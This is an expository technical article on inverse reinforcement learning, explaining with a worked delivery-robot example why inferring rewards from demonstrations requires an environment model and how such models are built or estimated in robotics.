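# Inverse reinforcement learning and the environment model: why a model is needed, and what happens to learned rewards when the environment changes

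## Background: inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what an agent, whether a person, an animal or a machine, is trying to achieve from a record of how it behaves. The result is a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, or to each action in a situation, according to how good it is for the agent. Roboticists use IRL to turn demonstrations by a skilled person into an objective for a machine. Economists do much the same with data on households and firms, under the name of dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application they know of uses Google Maps data from 110 million trips. Its developers estimated how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved a measure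 of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

Behaviour alone is rarely enough to infer a reward. A driver who leaves the motorway early may dislike motorways, or may know that an accident has blocked the road ahead. To tell these apart, an observer needs to know where each choice would have led. Most IRL methods therefore take two inputs, the demonstrations and information about how the environment responds to actions.

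### The forward problem

Both fields describe an agent and its environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in) and a set of actions. Its environment model, also called the dynamics, consists of transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The reward function r(s, a) gives the agent's gain at each step, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay.

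For example, suppose a delivery robot stands at a fork and has to reach a depot. The short path crosses ice, and in one step the robot either reaches the depot, with probability 0.8, or slides into a ditch, with probability 0.2. The long path is dry and always reaches the depot in two steps. The reward is 10 for reaching the depot, −10 for landing in the ditch and 0 for every other state. The trip ends at the depot or in the ditch, and γ is 0.9.

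A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state, V(s), is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there onwards if it follows a given policy. The value of an action adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of wherever the action leads, averaged over the possible next states:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), where the sum runs over all next states s′.

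For the icy path this comes to 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10) = 5.4. For the dry path it is 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1, so a robot that maximises reward takes the longer, dry path. The two paths would tie if the chance of slipping were 5 per cent.

Reinforcement learning is the forward version of the problem, in which the designer supplies the reward and the machine finds a good policy by trial and error. This works well where the reward is obvious, as in chess, where a win can count as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. Writing down a reward for cleaning a table or merging into traffic is much harder. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use merging to illustrate this. A designer can reward a car for matching the speed of the vehicles around it, but a safe merge also depends on the gaps in front and behind, and balancing these aims by hand takes a lot of trial and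 error.

### The inverse problem

Stuart Russell formulated the problem for machine learning in a 1998 abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*. The task is to determine the reward function that an agent is optimising, given three things: measurements of the agent's behaviour over time, in a variety of circumstances; measurements of its sensory inputs; and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's body.

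The behaviour shows what the agent chose, and the sensory inputs show what information it had when choosing. The model gives the consequences of each option, including those the agent rejected. Russell's mention of the body matters because an action's effect depends on the body that performs it. For example, a robot with studded wheels slips less often on ice than one with smooth wheels, so the two robots have different transition probabilities on the same ice.

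Later definitions usually drop the sensory inputs, on the assumption that the agent sees the full state. In Arora and Doshi's version, the learner starts with a set of demonstrations and an MDP whose reward is missing. The demonstrations are sequences of states and actions recorded from an agent called the expert. The learner then looks for the reward that best explains the demonstrations.

The question predates Russell's abstract. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace it to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer of optimal control could recover the cost function it minimises. They also cite economics research from the 1970s, including Thomas Sargent's study of labour demand, which Russell cites too. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave two reasons to study the problem, a practical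 one of teaching a machine a skill by example and a scientific one of finding out what a natural system is optimising.

Demonstrations are not always the best evidence of what somebody wants. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a 2018 research agenda, gives the example of a person who would like coffee at eight every morning. The person can say so in one sentence, but a learner that relies on behaviour has to watch them make coffee for several days. The agenda counts this as a shortcoming of IRL, which assumes that people act on their preferences directly even when they have a quicker way to communicate them. The objection is weaker for skills that are hard to put into words, such as flying a helicopter.

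### The soft-optimal expert

To infer a reward from behaviour, the learner must assume something about how the expert chooses. The simplest assumption is that the expert always takes the action with the highest value, but real records almost never fit it. If the robot's operator steers it onto the ice even once in a hundred trips, a strictly optimal expert with the rewards above could not have produced the data. Rawat and Rust describe this as a problem of statistical degeneracy, in which a model with one best action cannot explain why different people in the same observed state make different choices.

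Most recent theory therefore assumes a soft-optimal expert, who prefers better actions but chooses with some randomness. The probability of each action rises exponentially with its value:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) / λ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′) / λ), where the sum runs over all actions a′ available in s.

λ sets the amount of randomness. At λ = 1, the expert in the robot example takes the dry path on 94 per cent of trips, because the two values differ by 2.7 and 1 / (1 + exp(−2.7)) is about 0.94. At λ = 3, the share falls to 71 per cent. As λ approaches zero, the expert's behaviour approaches strict optimality. In longer problems, the values in the formula also depend on the randomness of the expert's later choices, but the robot makes only one real choice, so its values stay at 5.4 and 8.1.

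The formula has two interpretations. In machine learning, the expert maximises reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices, which measures how varied they are. In economics, each person has a single best action, but it depends partly on passing tastes that the observer cannot see. The same formula follows from a particular assumption about how those tastes vary. Rawat and Rust prefer the economic interpretation because they see no clear reason why people should care about the entropy of their own choices. Both interpretations predict the same behaviour, so the learner can use either.

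The assumption also makes the inverse problem better posed. A strictly optimal expert takes the dry path every time whether the slip probability is 6 per cent or 60, so its behaviour shows which path is better but not by how much. If the expert is soft-optimal and the learner knows λ, the learner can infer the difference in value from how often the expert takes each path. For example, odds of 94 to 6 correspond to a difference of about 2.7. Cao and colleagues add that a soft-optimal expert takes every action with positive probability, so a long enough record will show what each action does, provided that the expert can get from any state to any other. Maximum causal entropy IRL uses an expert of this kind. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) called it the most popular formulation of the problem.

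The formula is appealing in large part because it is convenient, but it treats every departure from the best action as noise or a hidden preference. It does not account for an expert who avoids the ice because of a mistaken belief about how slippery it is.

### Kinds of access to an environment

Russell's third input, the model, can reach the learner in different forms.

- **Known transition probabilities.** The learner has the full table of P(s′ | s, a) and can calculate the value of any action exactly. Arora and Doshi describe this as the classical setting for IRL. For the robot, it means knowing that the chance of slipping is 0.2.
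- **A simulator.** The learner can pick any state and action and draw a next state, as often as it likes, without seeing the probabilities behind the draw. It could send a simulated robot over the ice a thousand times and count roughly 200 falls.
- **A fixed set of recorded transitions.** The learner has a log of states, actions and next states, and cannot ask for more.

The last of these is the most restrictive, because the log covers only what somebody happened to do. Cao and colleagues estimate a transition probability by counting how often an action in a state led to each next state and dividing by the number of times the action was taken there. With unlimited data, this estimate converges on the true probability. But in 100 trips by the soft-optimal expert above, only about six cross the ice, and there is a 26 per cent chance (0.8⁶) that none of those six ends in the ditch, in which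 case the learner would conclude that the ice is perfectly safe.

Trial and error in the real world gives a robot more control over what it tries than a log does, but less than a simulator. The robot can choose its next action, but only from the state it is in, and it suffers the consequences of its mistakes. Rawat and Rust note that training increasingly happens in simulation for this reason, and because learning by trial and error usually takes far more attempts than are practical in the real world.

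A model-based method uses the transition probabilities, which are either supplied or estimated first. A model-free method uses transitions sampled from a simulator, a log or the world, without representing the probabilities explicitly. A method can therefore be model-free and still depend on information about the environment. Rawat and Rust observe that most recent successes of reinforcement learning came from running a model-free algorithm in a simulator built from a model. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) notes that IRL methods also generally assume information about the environment, either explicitly as a transition function or implicitly as trajectories, with only partial exceptions.

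### Why learn a reward at all

A simpler way to use demonstrations is to copy them. Behaviour cloning does this by fitting a policy that predicts the expert's action from the state. It needs no reward and, in its basic form, no environment model. It does not require the expert to be good at the task. It can work well. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes ALVINN, a late-1980s project at Carnegie Mellon University in which a network with a single hidden layer of five units learned to steer a vehicle from camera images and drove across North America.

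Copying an expert's policy can fail when the environment changes, because the policy suits the environment in which the expert used it. For example, if the expert takes a long path to avoid ice on a shorter one, a copied policy may still take the long path after the ice melts and the short path becomes safe.

| | Ice (slip probability 0.2) | Thaw (slip probability 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the short path | 5.4 | 9.0 |
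| Value of the dry path | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Soft-optimal expert (λ = 1) takes the dry path | 94% | 29% |

A robot that copied the expert on the ice still goes the long way on 94 per cent of trips after the thaw. It earns 8.16 on average, when it could earn 9. The loss is larger when the frost returns. A robot that copied an expert after the thaw still takes the short path on 71 per cent of trips, and earns 6.18 when it could earn 8.1. A robot that had the expert's reward could work out the better path in either season, as long as it also learned that the ice had gone or come back.

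Economists call this argument the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who made it in 1976 against contemporary forecasting models. People's decision rules are their best responses to the conditions they face, so a change in government policy changes the rules, and a model fitted to the old rules will mispredict. Cao and colleagues apply the point to IRL, arguing that predicting what agents will do in a changed environment requires knowing the rewards they actually face. Rawat and Rust give an example from Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had hardly varied, so past behaviour gave little direct evidence of what a cut would do. Kenneth Gillingham and co-authors instead estimated car owners' preferences and computed how they would behave under other tax rates. Rawat and Rust allow that a model of behaviour alone can make some of these predictions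 if past conditions varied enough. The argument for learning a reward is strongest when the data contain no close precedent for the new conditions.

IRL has relied on this reasoning from the start. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, call the reward, rather than the policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Arora and Doshi, who credit the point to Russell, write that even a slight change in the environment, such as noisier transitions, is likely to make a learned policy unusable, while the reward still transfers. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) list the idea only as a presupposition.

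That caution is reasonable. The Lucas critique gives a good reason to distrust copied policies in a new environment, but the robot in the table did well because it had the expert's true reward. A learner has only a reward that it inferred, using an environment model, from behaviour that many different rewards could explain. The claim that such a reward still leads to good behaviour after the dynamics change needs separate evidence.

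## Where the environment model enters the calculation

A simpler version of the robot's choice, with a single decision, no discounting and λ = 1, shows how an inferred reward depends on the environment model. The short path ends in the ditch with probability p and otherwise at the depot. The long path always reaches the depot but carries a penalty c for whatever the operator dislikes about the detour. Reaching the depot is worth 10 more than landing in the ditch. The learner is given all of this except c, along with data showing that the operator, who is the expert here, takes the long path on 90 per cent of trips.

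If the depot is worth G, the long path is worth G − c and the short path is worth G − 10p, because a slip costs 10 and happens with probability p. For a soft-optimal expert with λ = 1, the logarithm of the odds between two actions equals the difference in their values:

log(0.9 / 0.1) = (G − c) − (G − 10p) = 10p − c.

The left-hand side is 2.197, so c = 10p − 2.197. If the robot slips half the time, c is 2.803. If the learner does not know p, the equation has two unknowns and the operator's behaviour does not determine c. The cost would be near 7.8 if p were close to 1, and negative if p were below about 0.22, which would mean the operator likes the detour. Records of how the icy trips ended would help because they are evidence about p, while more records of which path the operator chose would only make the 90 per cent figure more precise.

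### Comparing the expert's action with the alternatives

When decisions follow one another, the value of an action also depends on what the agent does later. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell started with the case in which the learner knows the expert's whole policy and the expert always takes the best action. They let the reward depend only on the state. The expert's policy is then optimal if and only if

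(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every alternative action a.

R lists the reward of each state. P_π is a table with one row per state, and each row gives the probabilities of moving to each state when the expert's action is taken. P_a is the same table for the alternative action a, and I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The inequality has to hold in every row, so there is one comparison for each state and each alternative action.

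The formula is easiest to read from right to left. (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the value of every state when the agent follows the expert's policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) derives it from the definition of value in matrix form, V = R + γP_πV, which has a solution whenever γ is below 1. Multiplying by P_π − P_a gives the average value of the states that the expert's action leads to, minus the average value of the states that action a leads to. The immediate reward cancels because it is the same for every action in a state, as Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show. *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that if the inequality is strict throughout, the expert's policy is the only optimal one.

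The condition therefore depends on transition probabilities for both the actions the expert takes and those it rejects, but demonstrations can supply only the probabilities for the actions taken. If the operator were strictly optimal and took the long path every time, the condition would reduce to c ≤ 10p, or c ≤ 5 when p is 0.5. The demonstrations would then include no trips over the ice, so the learner would have to get p from another source.

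Even with p, many rewards satisfy the condition. Any penalty up to 5 fits the robot's behaviour, and a reward of zero everywhere fits in every problem. The Gradient describes two rules that Ng and Russell used to choose among the candidates. They preferred a reward that makes the expert's action much better than the next best, within a limit on the size of the rewards. They also preferred small rewards, especially ones that are zero in most states. Linear programming, a standard technique for optimising under linear constraints, finds the answer efficiently.

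These rules break ties but provide no evidence about the expert. In the robot example, if c cannot be negative, both rules select c = 0, because a detour with no penalty gives the widest margin and the smallest reward.

Recent work still states the problem in much the same way. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* treats the transition tables and the discount factor as fixed data and the reward as the only unknown. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a taxonomy of optimisation models, gives a version that penalises violations of the inequalities instead of forbidding them, and it also assumes a known, finite MDP.

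### Planning for each candidate reward

A learner usually has recorded trips rather than a complete policy. For this case, Ng and Russell replaced the condition with a loop. The learner starts with a random policy and finds a reward under which the expert does better than that policy. It then works out the best policy for that reward, adds it to the policies the expert is compared with, and repeats. In The Gradient's account, the learner estimates each policy's value by averaging the total reward over many trials, so it needs a simulator or a real environment to run them in.

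Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a loop of this kind with a guarantee on the result. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, such as which lane a car is in or whether it has just hit something. A policy's feature expectations are the discounted totals of these features that the policy produces on average:

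μ(π) = E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)], where φ(sₜ) lists the features of the state at step t.

The value of a policy is then w · μ(π), where w is the list of weights. Two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same reward whatever the weights are. A learner that matches the expert's feature expectations therefore does as well as the expert, even without finding out what the expert wants. Their procedure is as follows, with the setup split into two steps.

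1. Estimate the expert's feature expectations by averaging over the demonstrations.
2. Pick a random policy and compute its feature expectations.
3. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. Stop if this margin is small enough.
4. Compute the optimal policy for those weights.
5. Compute the feature expectations of the new policy, and return to step 3.

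Steps 2, 4 and 5 use the transition probabilities. Step 4 is a complete planning problem, and steps 2 and 5 predict what would happen if an agent followed a policy that the expert may never have used. Step 1 needs no model because the demonstrations already contain the consequences of the expert's actions.

The robot example shows what steps 4 and 5 contribute. Take two features, whether the robot used the long path and whether it ended in the ditch, and let p be 0.5. The operator's averages are 0.9 and 0.05. Always taking the long path gives 1 and 0, and always taking the short path gives 0 and 0.5. Mixing these two policies nine to one matches the operator's averages exactly. The learner can calculate this only if its environment model includes the 0.5 probability that the short path ends in the ditch.

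Abbeel and Ng proved an upper limit on the number of rounds. The limit grows slightly faster than the number of features, and rises steeply as γ approaches 1 or as the required match gets closer. In a driving simulator, they ran 30 rounds for each of five driving styles, solving a simplified version of the driving problem in each round. A two-minute demonstration was enough to reproduce each style, including one in which the driver hit as many cars as possible. The learned weights mostly made sense, with a negative weight on collisions for the careful driver and a positive one for the aggressive driver. But the guarantee covers only the learner's performance, and Abbeel and Ng say that the algorithm does not necessarily recover the expert's reward.

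Another of their experiments used a grid of 128 by 128 squares, in which 30 per cent of moves failed and sent the agent in a random direction. Their method needed far fewer demonstrations than three simpler methods that copied the expert's actions. The comparison slightly favours IRL because the learner had an exact planner for the grid and, according to a footnote, did not have to learn the transition probabilities from the demonstrations. The copying methods did not use that information.

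### Maximum-entropy IRL

Many policies and mixtures of policies can match the expert's feature expectations. To choose among them, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the most random distribution over paths that still matches those expectations. When each action has only one possible outcome, the probability of a path in this distribution rises exponentially with its total reward.

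The learner finds the weights by gradient ascent, which means making repeated small changes in the direction that makes the demonstrations more probable. For each weight, that direction is

the expert's feature count − Σ D(s) f(s), where D(s) is the expected number of visits to state s under the current weights and f(s) is the value of the feature there.

The learner lowers a feature's weight if the model predicts more of that feature than the expert produced, and raises it if the model predicts less. Finding D(s) takes two passes through the environment model. The backward pass starts from the final states and computes how attractive each action is, given everything that could follow it, which yields a policy. The forward pass starts from the initial state and applies this policy and the transition probabilities step by step to predict how often the agent will visit each state. Both passes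 use P(s′ | s, a), and the learner has to repeat them after every change to the weights.

In the robot example, the feature to match is the share of trips on the long path, and its weight is −c. With p = 0.5 and a soft-optimal operator, three trial costs give these results:

| Trial cost c | Predicted share on the long path | Operator's share minus prediction | Change to c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.3% | −9.3 points | Raise it |
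| 5 | 50.0% | +40.0 points | Lower it |
| 2.803 | 90.0% | 0 | None |

The procedure finds the same cost as the equation at the start of the section. In a problem with thousands of states, no such equation is available, so the learner has to search.

Ziebart and colleagues applied their method to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS records covered more than 100,000 miles. The environment was a road network with over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 possible turns as actions. The environment model was the map, which shows where every turn leads, including turns that no driver took. On trips held back for testing, the predicted route matched the driver's actual route for 79 per cent of the distance on average, compared with 72 per cent when drivers were assumed to take the fastest route. To save time, the team limited the calculation to a fixed set of reasonably good paths.

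That saving matters because planning is often the computationally demanding part of IRL. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes many IRL algorithms as nested, with an inner loop that finds the optimal policy for a given reward and an outer loop that adjusts the reward. According to Arora and Doshi, one of the main challenges of IRL is that the computation needed for a solution grows disproportionately with the size of the problem. The inner loop can be model-free, but then it needs sampled transitions for policies that the expert did not demonstrate.

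### Outcomes that the expert could not foresee

A left turn on a road map always leads to the same street, but on ice the operator chooses a path before knowing whether the robot will slip. The 2008 method handles such random outcomes with an approximation, which assumes that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. Its backward pass takes the exponential of the reward for each possible outcome and then averages the results.

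This goes badly wrong for the robot. Suppose the depot is worth 0 and the ditch −10, with p = 0.5. The average of exp(0) and exp(−10) is almost exactly 0.5, and its logarithm is −0.69. The calculation therefore treats the short path as only 0.69 worse than certain arrival at the depot, when the expected loss is 5. To explain why the operator takes the long path on 90 per cent of trips, the learner would need c = −1.50, which would imply that the operator enjoys the detour, even though the learner had the right value of p. This happens because good outcomes dominate an average of exponentials, so the calculation treats the operator as if they could count on being lucky.

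Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, removed the problem. They required each choice to depend only on what the agent has seen so far, because future states cannot influence earlier actions. The backward pass becomes

Q(s, a) = θ · f(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), with V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)),

where θ is the list of weights, f(s, a) the features, and the sum inside the logarithm runs over the available actions. The learner now averages the values of the possible outcomes before taking any exponential. The short path comes out 5 below the depot, as it should, and c returns to 2.803. This is the soft-optimal expert with λ = 1 and no discounting. Replacing the logarithm of the sum with a plain maximum turns the recursion into value iteration, a standard planning algorithm. The gradient is still the expert's feature counts minus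 the predicted ones.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the causal-entropy method on a simulated helicopter with random disturbances, using five imperfect demonstrations of hovering. A rival method, which looks for a reward that makes the demonstrations optimal, did poorly because no such reward existed. The causal-entropy controller did at least as well as the demonstrations on the original cost function. The causal-entropy method takes the helicopter's dynamics as given, and the formal statement of the optimisation problem includes the transition probabilities among its inputs.

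Other early work makes the same assumption. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir proposed inferring a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. They define IRL as learning the reward given the expert's behaviour and the system's dynamics.

### All the rewards that fit

Each of these methods returns one reward, or a distribution over rewards, and the answer depends partly on the method's own rules for choosing. Cao and colleagues instead describe every reward that could have produced a given soft-optimal policy. Their first theorem applies when the learner knows the policy exactly and every action has a positive probability. For any function v that assigns a number to each state, there is exactly one reward that produces the policy and makes v the value function:

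r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′), where the sum runs over all next states.

The first term comes from the observed behaviour and is higher for actions that the expert takes more often. In this term, λ converts the logarithm into units of reward. The other two terms give the value of the agent's present state minus the discounted value it can expect after the action. This correction is necessary because an expert may choose an action for its immediate reward or for where it leads, and the frequency of the choice reflects both. Only the last term contains the transition probabilities, and it uses them for every action in every state.

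Rearranging the expert's policy equation shows that every suitable reward has this form. For a soft-optimal expert, λ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a) / λ). Substituting r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for Q(s, a) and solving for r gives the formula, with V in place of v.

The converse, that any v will do, also holds. For any v, the formula gives a reward r. If v is the value function for r, then Q(s, a) equals λ log π(a | s) + v(s), and a soft-optimal expert will follow exactly the policy π. Cao and colleagues prove that v is the value function by considering the state in which the true value exceeds v by the most. They show that this largest gap is at most γ times itself, so it cannot be positive, because γ is below 1. A matching argument shows that the smallest gap cannot be negative, so the two functions are the same.

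Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions in each, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state. If every turn in the Pittsburgh network had its own reward, perfect knowledge of the drivers' behaviour would still leave more than 300,000 numbers undetermined. Ziebart and colleagues avoided this by assuming that the reward depends on only 22 features of the roads and turns.

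Applied to the robot, the theorem gives back the equation for the cost. The v(s) term is the same for both paths and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other:

r(long) − r(short) = log(0.9 / 0.1) − p × (v(depot) − v(ditch)) = 2.197 − 10p.

The left-hand side is −c, so c = 10p − 2.197 as before. The formula also shows that the learner used two facts that were not in the behaviour: the slip probability and the difference of 10 between the depot and the ditch.

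If v is zero in every state, the last two terms vanish, which removes the transition probabilities and leaves the reward as λ log π(a | s). Cao and colleagues suggest that many IRL methods tacitly do something equivalent, and so treat the expert as myopic, caring only about immediate reward. They derive this from the formula for path probabilities in maximum-entropy IRL. The criticism does not apply to the 2008 algorithm itself, whose backward pass weights each action by the rewards of all the paths that begin with it.

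For the robot, setting v to zero gives the long path a reward of −0.105 and the short path −2.303, and makes the depot and the ditch equally good. This reward reproduces the operator's choices perfectly and requires no knowledge of the ice. But it encodes only how often the operator chose each path, so after a thaw it would be no more useful to a robot than a copy of the operator's policy.

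## Building or estimating the model, and what it costs in robotics

To learn a reward that stays useful after a thaw, the learner needs the slip probability p. An engineer can build a simulator that includes the ice. Without a simulator, the learner can estimate p by counting slips in recorded trips or infer it from the operator's behavior. Roboticists often start with a simulator because the laws of mechanics supply most of the model, leaving only a few dozen numbers to measure.

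### Fitting a physics simulator to a robot

A physics simulator computes the next state from forces and masses, so nobody has to estimate a separate probability for every state and action. The simulator still needs the right masses, friction coefficients and motor delays. Adjusting these until the simulated robot moves like the real one is called system identification. Pieter Abbeel, Adam Coates and Andrew Ng similarly fitted a helicopter model to flight records from a human pilot at Stanford in the 2000s.

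Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, describe a recent procedure for legged robots:

1. Hang the robot in the air and make all its joints oscillate, slowly at first and then faster, for 20 to 60 seconds. Record the joint positions.
2. Replay the same commands on 4,096 simulated copies of the robot. Each copy has its own values for the inertia, damping, friction and position offset of every joint, and for one overall delay. A robot with twelve joints has 49 such numbers.
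3. Keep adjusting the numbers until the simulated joints follow the recorded ones. This takes 10 to 24 hours on a single graphics processor.

The legs must not touch anything, because contact adds forces that the robot cannot measure. The fit therefore provides no information about the ground, and Bjelonic and colleagues randomly vary the ground friction when they train a walking policy. For the delivery robot, p depends on the ground, so even a perfect model of its motors would leave p unknown.

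System identification can also fail when several sets of parameter values fit the recording equally well. Shin, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification*, give the example of an object that is pushed forward by a control input u and slowed by damping. In each time step, the object moves by θu − φv, where v is its velocity and θ and φ are unknown. Suppose v is half of u throughout the recording. The movement is then (θ − φ/2)u, so the data determine only θ − φ/2. If the estimate of φ is too high by 0.2 and the estimate of θ is too high by 0.1, the two errors cancel. The learner in the robot example has the same problem, because every pair of slip probability p and detour cost c that satisfies c = 10p − 2.197 explains the same behaviour.

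The remedy is to choose motions that separate the unknowns, such as alternating hard pushes with coasting. Shin and colleagues automate this by searching for ten-second motions in which each parameter has an effect that the others cannot reproduce. They tested the method on simulated robots, where the true parameters were known. For a humanoid with 68 parameters to estimate, the average error was 1.3 per cent of the search range, compared with 3.7 per cent for an earlier method that also looks for informative motions but separates the parameters less explicitly.

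Shin and colleagues also trained walking policies for a four-legged robot in the fitted simulators and ran them under the true dynamics, which were again simulated. A policy trained in the unfitted simulator fell in 22.4 per cent of trials. Fitting the simulator to ordinary walking motions cut this to 2.6 per cent, and fitting it to the specially designed motions cut it to 0.7 per cent, so most of the benefit came from fitting the simulator at all. The gains on a real humanoid were modest. The designed motions reduced prediction error by 14.4 per cent, compared with 11.9 per cent for ordinary ones, and they report only limited improvement in control.

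Identifying a robot's dynamics can take more work than the length of the recording suggests. *Tune to Learn* (2026) describes identifying a robot arm from four seconds of motion, but each setting of the arm's controller required a new recording. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the researchers first had to re-implement the controller so that the simulated and real arms computed forces in the same way. They found that a simulator's defaults could differ from the real implementation in subtle but important ways. They then fitted friction, motor inertia and delay. The simulated joints were then within about two degrees of the real ones, which was accurate enough for a policy trained in simulation to insert a peg on the real arm. Measurements can also damage equipment. A lever broke during one of Bjelonic and colleagues' tests on a single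 motor.

Robots also need measurements of the objects they handle. *D-REX* (2026) estimates an object's mass from a few human demonstrations and robot grasps, then scales the robot's grip force to that mass, because a grip that suits a light object is too weak for a heavy one.

Russell's model includes the agent's body, so a simulator for IRL has to model the demonstrator's body. If a person demonstrated a task with their own hands, the simulator needs the dynamics of a human arm, which measuring the robot's joints does not provide.

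### Scanning a scene or learning a world model

A simulator also needs a model of the robot's surroundings, and building one by hand used to take a lot of skilled work. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduces this work to less than an hour. The user films the scene and the robot for five to ten minutes. Software turns the video into a three-dimensional model in about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and the user then adds objects in less than five minutes.

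To check the result, Jain and colleagues ran the same robot policies in the real scenes and in the simulated ones. The average correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.9. This is good evidence that the simulator can be used to distinguish better policies from worse ones, which was its purpose. But IRL needs the probabilities themselves to be right. If a simulator halved every policy's success rate, its scores would still have a correlation of 1 with the real ones. An IRL learner that halved p from 0.5 to 0.25, however, would infer a detour cost of 0.303 instead of 2.803.

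Two projects automate more of the process. *GASE* (2026) uses arrays of panoramic cameras, and reports that policies trained in its reconstructed scenes performed within 10 per cent of policies trained on real data. The *SceneAgent* (2026) pipeline uses AI agents to reconstruct a scene, estimate its physical parameters and repair errors that show up when the simulator runs. Its evidence on real robots is preliminary. For the delivery robot, estimating the parameters is harder than reconstructing the scene, because a video shows where the ice is but gives only indirect evidence of how slippery it is.

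The alternative is to learn the dynamics from data with little or no built-in physics. A world model is a model, usually a neural network, that predicts what will happen next from the present state and an action. It can capture effects that nobody knows how to express as equations. But Bjelonic and colleagues rank world models among the more resource-intensive options for robots because they need extensive real-world interaction. Jain and colleagues also tested openly available video models, which predict future camera images from a robot's actions. These models did not represent physical interactions reliably, so they gave poor estimates of how well a policy would do.

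### Counting transitions in the demonstrations

Without a simulator, the learner can estimate the model by counting outcomes in the demonstrations, but these contain few examples of the actions the expert avoids.

Suppose the learner has 100 recorded trips. The operator took the long path on 90 of them, so only ten provide direct evidence about p. If the true value of p is 0.5, a slip rate estimated from ten crossings has a standard error of about 0.16. Because c = 10p − 2.197, the resulting standard error in the detour cost is about 1.6. Uncertainty in the operator's 90 per cent share contributes a standard error of only about 0.33.

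To find c to within 0.5 with 95 per cent confidence, even ignoring that second source of error, the learner needs p to within 0.05. That takes about 384 crossings of the ice, which the operator would need about 3,840 trips to produce. An operator who avoided the ice on 99 per cent of trips would need about 38,400. A more consistent expert therefore reveals less about the alternatives. A robot sent over the ice on purpose would need only the 384 crossings, but it would end up in the ditch on about half of them.

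Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, point out that data can be missing for states as well as actions. An expert who avoids bad situations doesn't demonstrate how to get out of them. One way to fill such gaps is to combine the counts with a prior guess that every outcome is equally likely. With no data, the estimate equals the guess, so for the icy path it would be p = 0.5, which is correct only by coincidence.

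### Inferring the dynamics from the expert's choices

Herman and colleagues noticed that the expert's choices in the demonstrations are a second kind of evidence about the dynamics, p. An expert who knows the ice is slippery will avoid it, so a detour around the ice suggests that it is slippery. But the expert might also take the detour because they like the longer path.

Observing the operator at a second fork can determine both c and the slip probability p. If the short path there is free of ice and the detour has the same cost c, the log odds of taking the long path are −c. An operator who takes it on 5.7 per cent of trips therefore has c = 2.803. The equation for the icy fork then gives p = (2.197 + 2.803) / 10 = 0.5, so the learner can estimate the slip probability without ever seeing the robot cross the ice. With 100 trips at each fork, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.05,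 a third of the error from counting slips in ten crossings.

Herman and colleagues turn the idea into a general method with three sets of unknowns: the reward, the real dynamics, and the dynamics that the expert believes in. The learner looks for the values that maximise

Σ [log π(a | s) + log P(s′ | s, a)], where the sum runs over every recorded step.

The first term measures how well the model explains the expert's choices. It depends on the reward and on the expert's beliefs about the dynamics, which together determine the soft-optimal policy π. The second term measures how well the model explains the outcomes, and depends only on the real dynamics. If the expert's beliefs are correct, both terms provide evidence about the same dynamics.

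The learner starts with transition probabilities estimated by counting. In each round, it computes the expert's policy under the current estimates, calculates how a small change in each unknown would alter that policy, and adjusts all the unknowns in the direction that makes the record more probable. This takes a lot of computation because every round requires solving a full planning problem and doing a further calculation for each unknown.

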